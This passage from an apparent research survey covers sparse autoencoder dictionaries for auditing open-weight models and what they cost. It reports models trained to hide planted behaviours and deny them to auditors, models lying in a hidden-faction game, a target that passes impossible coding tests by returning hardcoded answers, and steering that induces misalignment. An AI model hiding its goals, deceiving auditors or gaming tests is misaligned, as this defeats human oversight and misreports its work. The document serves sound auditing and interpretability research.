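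Each feature also accounts for only a small part of the change. The ten Llama features had cosine similarities of 0.08 to 0.13 with the direction of change, while the best of 131,072 random directions would reach about 0.07. The closest feature, with a similarity of 0.134, accounts for $0.134^2$, or about 1.8%, of the direction's squared length. The steering and removal experiments are much better evidence than the similarities that these features matter.

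In reply to a reader's question, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 features recurred in all three runs, including all ten of the chosen features. In Qwen, 158 recurred, but only five of the chosen ten did. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one fine-tuning run, but because every run used the same dictionary, it doesn't show that a second dictionary would contain the same features.

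The dictionary's training text seemed to matter. For layer 11 of Llama, a dictionary trained only on the Pile found substantially fewer features related to misalignment than dictionaries whose training text included chat. OpenAI found such features using only pretraining text, but its dictionary had 16 times as many features and about 200 times as much training text. Adding chat logs may let outsiders find such features with smaller dictionaries and less training text.

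Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended the work to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to near normal. They also searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

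Researchers can calculate the direction in which fine-tuning moved a model, and steer with it, without a dictionary. The dictionary contributed a way to break that direction into parts, such as sarcasm and villainy, and to read and test each part separately. The work also extended a claim about a closed model to models that anyone can examine, although it doesn't establish anything for certain about GPT-4o.

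### Finding planted behaviours

The persona researchers already knew that their models were misaligned. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether a dictionary helps an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two methods of training the models not to confess, which gave 56 target models.

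The auditor was an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. They ran the agent 16 times on every target with every tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

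The dictionary tool used Goodfire's layer-50 dictionary and its labels to give the agent a list of the strongest features in the target's activations on 50 fixed prompts. Before the agent saw the list, another copy of Claude Haiku removed features that only tracked syntax, along with token positions where the active features had no common theme.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The dictionary gave little benefit on any type of target. The best tool raised the success rate to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

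The dictionary did help in one case that the researchers describe in detail. The target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The dictionary tool listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Other tools helped even more:

| Agent's tools | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
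| Chat alone | 1 of 16 |
| Chat and Goodfire's dictionary | 8 of 16 |
| Chat and an activation oracle | 14 of 16 |
| Chat and many generated response openings | 15 of 16 |
| Chat and many generated texts to continue | 15 of 16 |

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Like a dictionary, it needs access to that model's internals, but it describes them in sentences rather than as a list of features.

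In another case, the target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The dictionary tool gave a useful clue by listing features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic coding questions and failed to find the behaviour. A more capable agent might have followed the clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect tool design to matter less as agents improve.

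The test may underestimate what a dictionary can do. The agent couldn't choose the prompts on which it saw features, and Goodfire had trained the dictionary on the original Llama, not the modified targets. The tool also ranked features by strength alone. The persona researchers had compared features with the original model's, but this tool didn't, so its list included everything that was normally active on those prompts.

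However, narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces inside a model than misbehaviour that arises gradually in ordinary training, which would make these targets unusually easy for interpretability tools. Those tools also did worse on harder targets. When targets were trained not to confess with the stronger method, the agent did on average 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the five tools that used the target's internals than with chat alone.

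### Do "deception" features fire when a model lies?

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested features labelled as deception on models that were clearly saying something false. The researchers adapted a party game in which players belong to secret factions. They gave each model an invented history of the game and told it that it was the secret leader of one side. Other players then demanded to know its loyalty. Lying was the easiest way to win. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had as few as two trials.

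The study used Gemma Scope to see which features fired during the lies. Gemma's features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not fire in most of them. Of the features expected to fire, only one for secrecy did so reliably. Because Gemma Scope was released by the model's developer, this is evidence about automatic labels in general rather than community dictionaries in particular.

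Researchers used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B to test whether steering could stop the model from lying in a version of the game where the factions were snails and slugs. No matter how far they raised or lowered more than 100 features related to deception, Llama kept claiming to be a snail when it was the slugs' leader. Lowering a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so steering could control a topic.

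The contrast with bananas suggests a problem with the labels. A "deception" feature may activate mostly on passages about people deceiving each other. Such a feature can track deception as a topic without tracking whether the model's own statement is false. The models could also have represented the lie in the game as skilful play, since the instructions told them to play ruthlessly to win.

Llama may have a feature for lying even though DeLeeuw and colleagues failed to stop the lies. Goodfire's dictionary may lack that feature, because it covers only one layer and Goodfire had removed some features for malicious behaviour. If DeLeeuw and colleagues lowered features one at a time, near-duplicates could also have sustained the lying. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) report in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that Llama 3.3 70B can recover from steering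 partway through an answer, with phrases like "wait, that's not right". But they saw this explicit kind of recovery in only 3.8% of cases, so it is unlikely to explain a failure across so many features.

Anthropic had more success with its own dictionary for its closed model Claude 3 Sonnet, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024). In one test, Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word. The researchers found a feature for internal conflict among those active just before the answer. Raising it made Claude reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also worked, and raising one for secrecy made Claude plan to lie to the user.

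The models and dictionaries differed, so the comparison can't show exactly why Anthropic succeeded. One likely reason is that Anthropic found the internal-conflict feature by examining the false answer, whereas DeLeeuw and colleagues searched for labels about deception. A search for "deception" would have missed a feature labelled as internal conflict.

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists the ten features that occurred most often in a set of deception prompts. Their labels include "obscuring information", "data privacy", "negation" and "masking or delays", and none contains the word "deception". Some of these features may reflect the subject of the prompts more than the act of deceiving. In either case, searching the labels for keywords is a bad way to choose which features to monitor.

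DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried an approach that doesn't depend on labels. They gave a 70B Llama model 149 prompts meant to elicit insider trading, then compared dictionary features between responses in which it made the trade and those in which it refused. The two groups separated in plots of the features from both Goodfire's 8B and 70B dictionaries.

They interpret this as a possible signal for compliance checks. But the most distinctive features in the 8B dictionary were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that places a trade will contain trade instructions, so the features may just reflect the response's text, and a keyword filter might work as well. The model and dictionary in the 70B analysis may also be mismatched, because the researchers cite a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, while Goodfire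 trained its dictionary on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

### Deception features and claims of consciousness

Feature labels matter most in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025), which used the same Goodfire dictionary to investigate whether a model's claims about itself are sincere. The researchers told models to keep focusing on their own focus, using prompts that did not mention consciousness. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B whether it was subjectively conscious, and steered it with features labelled as deception or roleplay.

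Raising these features made Llama claim experience less often, the opposite of what one might expect if such claims were a performance. The researchers adjusted a random combination of two to four features in each of 50 trials per setting. Llama said it was conscious in 96% of trials when they lowered the features and in 16% when they raised them. It never claimed experience in either setting after prompts about Roman history or consciousness as a concept, or with no preparation.

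Berg and colleagues tested whether the features affect honesty more generally by using TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama's answers were truthful 44% of the time with the features lowered and 20% with them raised. They argue that the results, taken at face value, suggest the model may be roleplaying when it denies having experience, but they do not claim that it is conscious.

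The steering effect is large, but the argument depends on the feature labels being accurate. One of the six features that Berg and colleagues show individually is labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". DeLeeuw and colleagues steered the same model with a feature of the same name, probably the same feature, and the model still lied. If the model still tells plain lies when the feature is lowered, lowering it doesn't necessarily make the model's answers more honest.

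Llama's answers suggest another explanation, which is that the features make the model talk about deception and artificiality. With the features raised, its answers included "My words are a fabrication of awareness" and a description of itself as a machine built to maintain an illusion. A model pushed towards that subject might well deny being conscious, whether or not the denial is sincere.

The TruthfulQA result is also ambiguous because it compares lowering the features with raising them, not with the unsteered model's score. Lowering them may make Llama more truthful, or raising them may make its answers worse. A language model graded the answers as "truthful" or "deceptive" from the question and answer alone, so it could easily confuse an error with a lie.

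Berg and colleagues considered whether lowering the features just undoes the training that teaches chatbots to deny being conscious. They steered Llama on prompts involving violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content, which such training also discourages, and found no systematic effect. However, most scores were near the bottom of the five-point scale whether the features were lowered or raised, so the test could have missed a small effect. The average toxicity score did rise, from 1.00 with the features lowered to 2.05 with them raised. The researchers accept that they would need to test base models to fully rule out the training explanation.

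In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues steered their Llama models towards honesty with a direction calculated from honest and dishonest answers. The steered models often admitted to misalignment they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. That direction is different from Goodfire's features, but the result is another reason for caution, because it shows that steering a model towards "honesty" can make it more likely to make false admissions about itself.

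A stronger version of Berg and colleagues' experiment would include, as controls, the unsteered model and unrelated features raised or lowered by the same amount. It would also test whether the chosen features change the rate of known lies, including in games like DeLeeuw and colleagues'. Anyone repeating the work would now need to run Goodfire's downloadable dictionary.

The dictionary gave the researchers a set of directions that strongly changed the model's answers, but it didn't provide a reliable interpretation of them. The researchers would have been unlikely to find exactly those directions by prompting.

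### Comparisons with simpler tools

The usual alternative for detecting a known concept is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers. Probes need no dictionary, and in several comparisons they do at least as well as dictionary features.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino tested whether activity inside Qwen3.6-27B shows if the model recognises the person or thing in a question. The best single dictionary feature had an AUROC of 0.814 and a probe had 0.887. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The difference was not statistically significant, so the two may be equally good, but the dictionary gave no advantage for the extra work it required. Choosing the best feature required labelled examples, as did training the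 probe.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares deception probes on Gemma 2 27B's ordinary activations with probes on dictionary features from the same layer. The dictionary features did not clearly improve the probes overall. They did help some probes in one setting, where the model was under pressure to cause harm, perhaps because they separated deception from other safety-related signals. This suggests that a dictionary can sometimes usefully supplement a probe, though it seldom replaces one.

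For steering, AxBench, which *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) cites, has the subtitle "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders".

Other researchers question whether standard tests show that a dictionary has learned anything. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) cites Korznikov and colleagues, who found that random features performed about as well as trained dictionaries on tests of interpretability, concept detection and targeted changes to a model. It also cites Ronge and colleagues, who found that the effects of steering Llama 3.1 depended heavily on the layer, strength and context.

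These findings weaken any claim that rests on a good benchmark score or a single striking demonstration. They matter less for a feature with a large, specific effect that random features don't have. Arditi and colleagues compared how their chosen features and 100 random ones changed during fine-tuning, and the chosen ones strengthened more in the model trained on bad advice. Removing ten random features and measuring misalignment again would test their removal experiment more directly.

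### Are dictionaries better for discovery?

A defender of dictionaries can accept most of this and still argue that they should be judged on whether they reveal things researchers would otherwise have missed. On this view, detecting known concepts was never their main purpose. A dictionary offers a list of candidates before anyone knows what to look for, while a probe can find only what its labelled examples describe.

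The persona studies support this reply. Neither team had to decide in advance that sarcasm or fictional villains might be involved, because they found these candidates by ranking the features. People still made important choices. Arditi and colleagues picked ten features from 200 partly by hand, using scores for relevance to misalignment as a guide. The search also required the model from before the harmful training, since a reviewer with only the final model would have had no change to analyse.

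AuditBench tests discovery more directly, because the agent had to work out an unknown behaviour. The dictionary did poorly on this test. It pointed towards the right subject in the regulation and programming cases, but the agent could use only one of those clues, and prompting found the regulation bias more often. So the reply is plausible as a claim about what a dictionary can reveal, but it doesn't show that a dictionary is the best way to reveal it.

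In the experiments on lying and consciousness, the researchers started with a familiar concept and searched for labels that matched it, so these experiments mostly don't test the reply. The experiments' problems are a reason not to use automatic labels as ready-made detectors, but they don't show what a search without labels would find.

An obvious next test would combine the two approaches by giving AuditBench's agent a list of the features that changed most between the original Llama and each target. Outsiders could run this test because the original weights and Goodfire's dictionary are both public, but they would need to compare the results with those of methods that don't use a dictionary. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning identified the training topic significantly more accurately than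 agents that relied on prompts. They also cite a 2026 paper by Kempf and colleagues, whose title includes the conclusion that "simple LLM baselines are competitive" for comparing models.

### Use in official reviews

It is unclear whether any published safety case, system card or official evaluation has relied on a community dictionary. The studies described here are research projects. AuditBench comes closest to an official review because several of its authors work at Anthropic and it imitates a real audit, but the researchers altered its target models on purpose.

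The dictionary used for Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 was presumably Anthropic's own, since Claude's weights are not public. Outsiders can review an open-weight model without the developer's help, so a community dictionary is more likely to appear in a review of that kind.

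## How much compute does a frontier-scale dictionary take?

At October 2026 rental prices, the compute for a modest dictionary on one layer of a trillion-parameter model costs about $1,400, assuming everything works the first time. This dictionary would have 131,072 features, the width EleutherAI used for Llama 3 8B. One with 16 million features, on the scale of the dictionary Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-4, would cost about $123,000. Both figures combine a measured cost for running the model with an estimate for training the dictionary. They exclude labelling the features, which can cost more than everything else.

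### Collecting the activations

Training a dictionary first requires harvesting, which means running the language model over a large amount of text and recording its activations. The best public measurement comes from Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which describes a harvest from Kimi K2 Thinking. This reasoning model has one trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them on each token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*. It has 61 layers and a residual stream of 7,168 numbers, the same length as R1's.

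Goodfire recorded the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens. The model runs on a node of eight GPUs, and each node processed 14,000 tokens a second, so the total was

$$\frac{3 \times 10^9\ \text{tokens}}{14{,}000\ \text{tokens per second}} \approx 59.5\ \text{node-hours}, \qquad 59.5 \times 8 \approx 476\ \text{GPU-hours}$$

With ten nodes running at once, the job takes about six hours.

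The cost depends on where one rents the GPUs. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers of specialised GPU clouds paid $2.74 an hour for an Nvidia H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Amazon charges $47.757 an hour for a node of eight, or $5.97 per GPU, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). The harvest would cost about $1,300 at the transaction price, $1,700 at the advertised price and $2,800 at Amazon's. The estimates below use $2.74, and renting from Amazon would roughly double them.

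Goodfire doesn't name the GPUs it used, and they may not have been H100s. Willison's blog post *Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the size of the model's weights as 594 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, so the weights would leave little room for anything else. Nvidia's H200 has more memory but costs more. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* reports a price of $18.37 an hour for four, or about $4.59 each. At that rate, 476 GPU-hours would cost about $2,200.

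Three billion tokens may also be too few. Goodfire describes the harvest as an initial pass, and EleutherAI used 8.5 billion tokens for a model with 8 billion parameters. Harvesting 8.5 billion tokens from Kimi K2 Thinking would take about 1,350 GPU-hours and cost about $3,700.

### Storing them

Goodfire's activations took up about 33 TB after compression, or 11,000 bytes per token. If they were originally in the usual 16-bit format, they would have taken up about 43 TB uncompressed, so compression saved roughly a quarter.

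Storage becomes a much bigger problem when a project covers the whole model. At the same rate, activations from all 61 layers would take up about 2 petabytes, and recording four points in each layer would take about 8 petabytes. For comparison, Google stored about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2.

A team can avoid storing activations by training the dictionaries while the language model runs and discarding each batch after use. But trying another seed or sparsity level later requires running the model again, which costs about another $1,300. A team that knows from the start that it wants five seeds can train all five on the same stream of activations. Storing the activations makes more sense when a team is still experimenting with settings.

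Goodfire trained a dictionary on activations from Kimi and used it to steer the model's reasoning, but Goodfire's Hugging Face page includes neither the dictionary nor the activations. Anyone who wants to check the features would have to spend the compute to collect the activations again.

### Training the dictionary

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a dictionary is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

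Each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations per token when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation, and about four more when the training algorithm works out how to adjust it. For a dictionary with 131,072 features on Kimi's residual stream, the two matrices contain

$$2 \times 7{,}168 \times 131{,}072 \approx 1.88 \times 10^9\ \text{parameters}$$

Training on 3 billion tokens then takes

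$$6 \times 1.88 \times 10^9 \times 3 \times 10^9 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{19}\ \text{operations}$$

An H100 can do at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training reaches 40% of that speed, a reasonable but unmeasured assumption, the run takes about 24 hours on one GPU and costs about $65. Collecting the activations costs 20 times as much.

Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. OpenAI hasn't published the length of GPT-4's residual stream, but if it were 7,168 numbers, like Kimi's, the dictionary would have about 229 billion parameters. Training it would take about $5.5 \times 10^{22}$ operations, or 39,000 GPU-hours.

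At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $106,000. Harvesting activations from 40 billion tokens at Goodfire's speed would take another 6,350 GPU-hours and cost about $17,000. For Kimi K2 Thinking, training costs more than harvesting once the dictionary is wider than about 2.6 million features, regardless of how much text is used.

Memory also limits training. With ordinary settings, each parameter takes about 16 bytes, which store the parameter, its gradient and the optimizer's two running averages. The narrower dictionary needs about 30 GB and fits on one H100. The one with 16 million features needs about 3.7 TB, more than the combined memory of 45 H100s. Gao and colleagues split their dictionary into 512 parts.

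Wider dictionaries also need more text. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as the 0.65 power of the number of features. A dictionary ten times as wide would need about 4.5 times as many tokens, and so about 45 times as much computation. They expect this trend to break down eventually, because otherwise each feature would appear in less and less of the training text.

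Gao and colleagues at OpenAI didn't have enough computing power to train their 16-million-feature dictionary until it stopped improving. The $123,000 estimate is therefore for matching their training run, and a fully trained dictionary of that width would cost more.

### How the bill grows

The language model computes every layer each time it processes a token, so a single run over the training tokens can supply activations for dictionaries at many layers, points within a layer and random seeds. Only the training compute grows with the number of dictionaries. The table shows estimates for Kimi K2 Thinking. Each dictionary has 131,072 features and trains on 3 billion tokens unless its row gives other figures.

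| What the team trains | Dictionaries | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 | 500 | $1,400 |
| One layer, five seeds | 5 | 595 | $1,600 |
| One layer, about 1 million features | 1 | 670 | $1,800 |
| All 61 layers | 61 | 1,900 | $5,300 |
| All 61 layers, four points in each | 244 | 6,300 | $17,200 |
| All 61 layers, four points in each, five seeds | 1,220 | 29,400 | $80,700 |
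| One layer, 16 million features, 40 billion tokens | 1 | 45,000 | $123,000 |
| All 61 layers, 16 million features, 40 billion tokens | 61 | 2.4 million | $6.5 million |

Extra seeds are the best value for a safety reviewer. Going from one seed to five adds only about $260 and shows which features recur across seeds. Testing whether a feature depends on the training text requires paying for a second harvest. Five seeds on one collection of text and a sixth dictionary on another would cost about $3,000.

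The rows for all 61 layers are probably too low. Goodfire measured its speed while copying only one layer's activations off the GPUs, at about 0.2 GB a second per node. Copying all 61 would require about 12 GB a second per node, which could slow down the model or require faster storage.

The row for a million features is optimistic for another reason. It assumes the same 3 billion training tokens. If the trend Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4 applies to Kimi, a dictionary eight times as wide would need about four times as much text to train equally well.

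### What these estimates leave out

The table leaves out failed runs and experiments to find good settings. This is tolerable for a dictionary with 131,072 features, where twenty full-length trial runs would take about 475 GPU-hours, roughly doubling the project's compute. But a single failed run of the 16-million-feature dictionary would waste up to $106,000. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by finding the best learning rates for small dictionaries and extrapolating to larger ones.

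The 40% assumption may also be too high for the largest dictionaries, because GPUs that share one dictionary spend time exchanging data. Gao and colleagues found that a straightforward implementation could be ten times slower than their optimized one at the largest scale.

Goodfire's six hours also don't include generating text. Its harvest used existing text, which a model can process much faster than it can write. A dictionary meant to cover a model's own reasoning needs examples of that reasoning, so someone has to generate them first or use a public collection, as OpenMOSS did with OpenR1-Math.

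Evaluation adds a little more. *AxBench* tests include steering a model towards a list of concepts and asking another model to judge the results. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) puts the judge's fees at about $5 per dictionary, not counting the time on two GPUs. At that rate, the fees for a suite of 1,220 dictionaries would cost about $6,100.

Even outsiders with enough money can't always rent GPUs. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026. Its index of H100 prices fell from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025 and has barely changed since, so cheaper rentals may not bring down the cost of a large project.

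### Labelling the features

The cost of labelling features varies far more than the cost of computing, because it depends on which model writes the labels and how carefully anyone checks them. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

Most of the saving came from shorter scoring prompts. The earlier approach used a model to predict the feature's strength on every token, which required about 24,000 prompt tokens for five passages. EleutherAI instead asked a model which passages contained the feature, using fewer than 800 tokens.

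The first two rows of the table update these estimates by applying current prices to EleutherAI's token counts, which were about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens per label. Tom's Hardware lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens during off-peak times, and Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20. The updated estimates are low because a model that reasons before answering writes more than 30 tokens.

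| Method | Cost per feature | Cost for 131,072 features |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, no scoring | $0.00016 | $21 |
| One prompt to Claude Opus 5.5, no scoring | $0.0045 | $580 |
| Agent using GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $790 |
| GPT-4.1, with scoring | $0.09 | $12,100 |
| Agent using frontier models | under $0.13 | under $17,100 |

The agent figures come from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026). The agent proposes a label, writes test passages, checks whether the feature fires on them, and revises the label over four rounds. This took 13 calls to a language model and cost 34 times as much as asking once for a label. The researchers measured the GPT-4o mini cost on only 26 features and projected the frontier cost from published prices.

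The GPT-4.1 figure comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which reports spending about $50 to label and score 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B. Writing the labels cost $5 and scoring them cost $45, so a low quoted price may mean that nobody checked the labels thoroughly. At $50 per 540 features, labelling and scoring 16 million would cost about $1.5 million, twelve times as much as the computing.

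Paying to have labels scored does not guarantee that they are good. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored scoring runs for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. In each run, a language model saw passages with some tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens matched the label. The software usually puts the token that activates the feature most strongly in the middle of a genuine example, so a rule that outputs "yes" whenever the middle token is marked can score well without using the label.

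The rule's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on genuine and false examples) was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. Chen found no sign that the language models were using the shortcut, but few of the examples could have revealed it. A team that pays for scoring should also score some shuffled labels, which costs little and shows how much of the score depends on the label's content.

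### Ways to cut the cost

Running the language model on software built for fast inference has produced the largest measured saving at this scale. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach on the same ten nodes would have taken close to a week instead of six hours. A full week would use about 13,400 GPU-hours and cost about $37,000, nearly 30 times as much as the six-hour run.

The harvest may be able to run faster still. A language model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, so Goodfire's nodes were doing roughly $9 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. If the GPUs were H100s, that is about 11% of their maximum speed. Reaching 40% would reduce the harvest to about 135 GPU-hours, or $370. This estimate ignores some of the work in the attention layers, and moving data between GPUs may make 40% unrealistic for such a large model.

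Stopping the language model at the layer of interest would also reduce computation, since the layers above it don't affect the recorded activation. For a dictionary at layer 30 of 61, this would roughly halve the computation, unless Goodfire's run already stopped early.

Training the dictionary itself could take less compute, mainly because only a few features are active on each token. The encoder has to check every feature to find the active ones, but the rest of the training step can skip the inactive ones. This check accounts for about a sixth of the operations in the standard estimate, so Gao and colleagues calculate that software designed for sparse features could in theory cut the computation by up to a factor of six.

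This would save at most $54 for the dictionary with 131,072 features. For the one with 16 million, it could cut the training cost from $106,000 to about $18,000, and the total with harvesting to about $35,000. Gao and colleagues report that the encoder's check took up much of the computation in practice, so they probably achieved a good part of this saving.

Starting from an existing dictionary can reduce both harvesting and training. Adapting Mistral-7B's dictionary to its chat model took 5 million tokens. At Goodfire's speed, a single node could harvest that many from Kimi K2 Thinking in six minutes. But this only works if someone has released a dictionary for a closely related model, and the labels would still need checking.

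Using less text is the easiest way to save money, but it can make the features less reproducible. Saving a few hundred dollars on harvesting this way is probably a mistake for a reviewer who needs others to be able to find the same feature.

Labelling only the relevant features saves more than switching to a cheaper labelling model. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) tests this on dictionaries that span several layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each active feature affects the model's output, then labels only those with the largest effects. In both models, 100 features chosen this way preserved the model's behaviour about as well as 4,000 active features chosen at random.

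With a refinement that accounts for how features work together, 50 features did about as well as 75 chosen by the basic method, cutting the labelling bill by another third. The approach suits a reviewer investigating a particular behaviour. It doesn't produce a searchable list of everything in the dictionary, and it could miss a harmful feature that the chosen prompts never activate.

### Who can afford it

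An individual can afford to train a dictionary for one layer of a small model. The July 2026 dictionary for Qwen3 8B, with 65,536 features and 100 million training tokens, would take an estimated one to five hours on a rented H100 and cost less than $15. Such small releases are now common. For example, Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* describes a publicly downloadable dictionary with 16,384 features.

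Some individuals could also afford to train a dictionary on one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking from their savings, at $1,400 to $3,000 depending on the provider. But a mistake that ruins the collected activations would cost about as much as the whole project, so an individual would need to test everything on a smaller model first.

A university group could reasonably aim to check a published finding on a trillion-parameter model. This would take six dictionaries to vary the seed and the text, costing about $3,000 at the transaction price and perhaps twice that with trial runs. A group with its own GPUs could instead build a suite for smaller models. Researchers at Alibaba (He et al.) used 14 Nvidia H20-3e GPUs to cover three points in every layer of Qwen3's 1.7B and 4B models, plus the first nine layers of the 8B model. They describe training a full suite for large models as highly resource-intensive.

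A funded nonprofit could probably train dictionaries at four points in every layer of Kimi K2 Thinking for about $17,000, or perhaps $50,000 with trial runs and storage. Labeling would be a bigger problem. The 244 dictionaries would contain 32 million features, which would cost about $5,000 to label with one cheap prompt each but $3 million at the rate of the GPT-4.1 study. The nonprofit would probably have to label features as people needed them. It could also train a single dictionary with 16 million features, but that would cost at least $123,000 and have to be a major project.

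A government institute could afford to train that dictionary with several random seeds, which would show whether the rarest features recur. It could also repeat the work whenever an important model comes out. Training dictionaries with 16 million features at every layer would cost $6.5 million for one model, which would be hard for even an institute to justify, especially when a reviewer could first use cheap, narrow dictionaries to find the layers that matter.

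### The largest open models of 2026

Open models are now much larger than Kimi K2 Thinking. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Alibaba has previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-Max, and promised to release its weights.

The cost of harvesting should grow more slowly than these totals, because each token uses only part of the model. Kimi K3 uses an estimated 50 billion parameters per token, about 1.6 times as many as K2 Thinking. At the same hardware efficiency, harvesting 3 billion tokens would take about 740 GPU-hours and cost $2,000. Training a dictionary of the same width would cost no more than before unless K3's activation vectors are longer.

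The memory needed grows with K3's full 2.8 trillion parameters. If its weights are stored as compactly as K2 Thinking's, they take up about 1.7 TB, more than two nodes of eight H100s each can hold. A team would have to rent at least three nodes, for about $143 an hour at Amazon's price, and make them work together as one machine. The cheapest approach to K2 Thinking, renting a single node for two or three days, therefore wouldn't work for K3.

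Examples of K3's own reasoning would be the most expensive part. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so 3 billion tokens would cost $45,000, over 20 times the estimated cost of the harvest. Outsiders would probably mix a smaller amount of K3's output with ordinary text.

K3's design could also make one layer's dictionary less informative. K3 replaces the usual running sum of layer outputs with Attention Residuals, which group the layers into blocks and let each layer weight the output of each earlier block separately. A later layer could therefore use information that is weak or absent at the point where the dictionary was trained. Reviewers might need dictionaries at several blocks to cover what a single residual-stream dictionary covers in K2 Thinking, but nobody appears to have tested this on K3.

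## What skills, software and access do outsiders need?

Anyone who can write Python can train a dictionary on a model of about 8 billion parameters with free software. Above about 70 billion parameters, the hardest part is recording the activations, which requires an engineer who can modify the software that runs the model. No one is known to have used a public library for the whole process of training a dictionary on a model that large. Whatever the model's size, judging whether a dictionary is good takes research experience, and AI coding agents have so far helped less with that than with writing code.

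### The steps of the work

| Step | What the team does | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the model | loads the weights, splits them across GPUs and runs text through them | operating distributed systems |
| Capture activations | copies the vectors out and records which token each belongs to | modifying inference software |
| Train | chooses the width, sparsity and learning rate, and keeps features from dying | machine-learning engineering |
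| Check quality | measures reconstruction, sparsity and damage to the model's predictions | statistics |
| Label | prompts a language model for labels and tests them on new passages | designing tests and reading many examples |
| Intervene | raises or removes features and compares the results with controls | experimental design |

The first two steps change most with model size. An 8B model takes about 16 GB in the usual 16-bit format and fits on one GPU. Alan Cooney's *vLLM-Lens* (2026), a tool for reading activations, needed 16 Nvidia H100s in four machines for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. Each machine held a quarter of the layers and split each of those layers across its four GPUs.

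Training a dictionary varies less with the size of the language model, because the dictionary only receives vectors. OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders* shows beginners how to train one on a 160-million-parameter model, from loading the text to saving the result. The software records variance explained and L0 during training.

A safety reviewer should choose the pretraining text deliberately, because it affects which features the dictionary learns. The guide's advice that the choice often makes little difference may still be true of reconstruction.

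The last three steps need less engineering and more judgement. Software can calculate the scores, but a person has to choose the right control and notice when a good reconstruction score comes from a few massive activations, or when a label describes only a comma.

### Capturing activations from a fast server

With a small model, a researcher can attach a short piece of code to one layer and save whatever passes through it. This is too slow for a trillion-parameter model, because processing 3 billion tokens at 100 tokens a second would take about a year.

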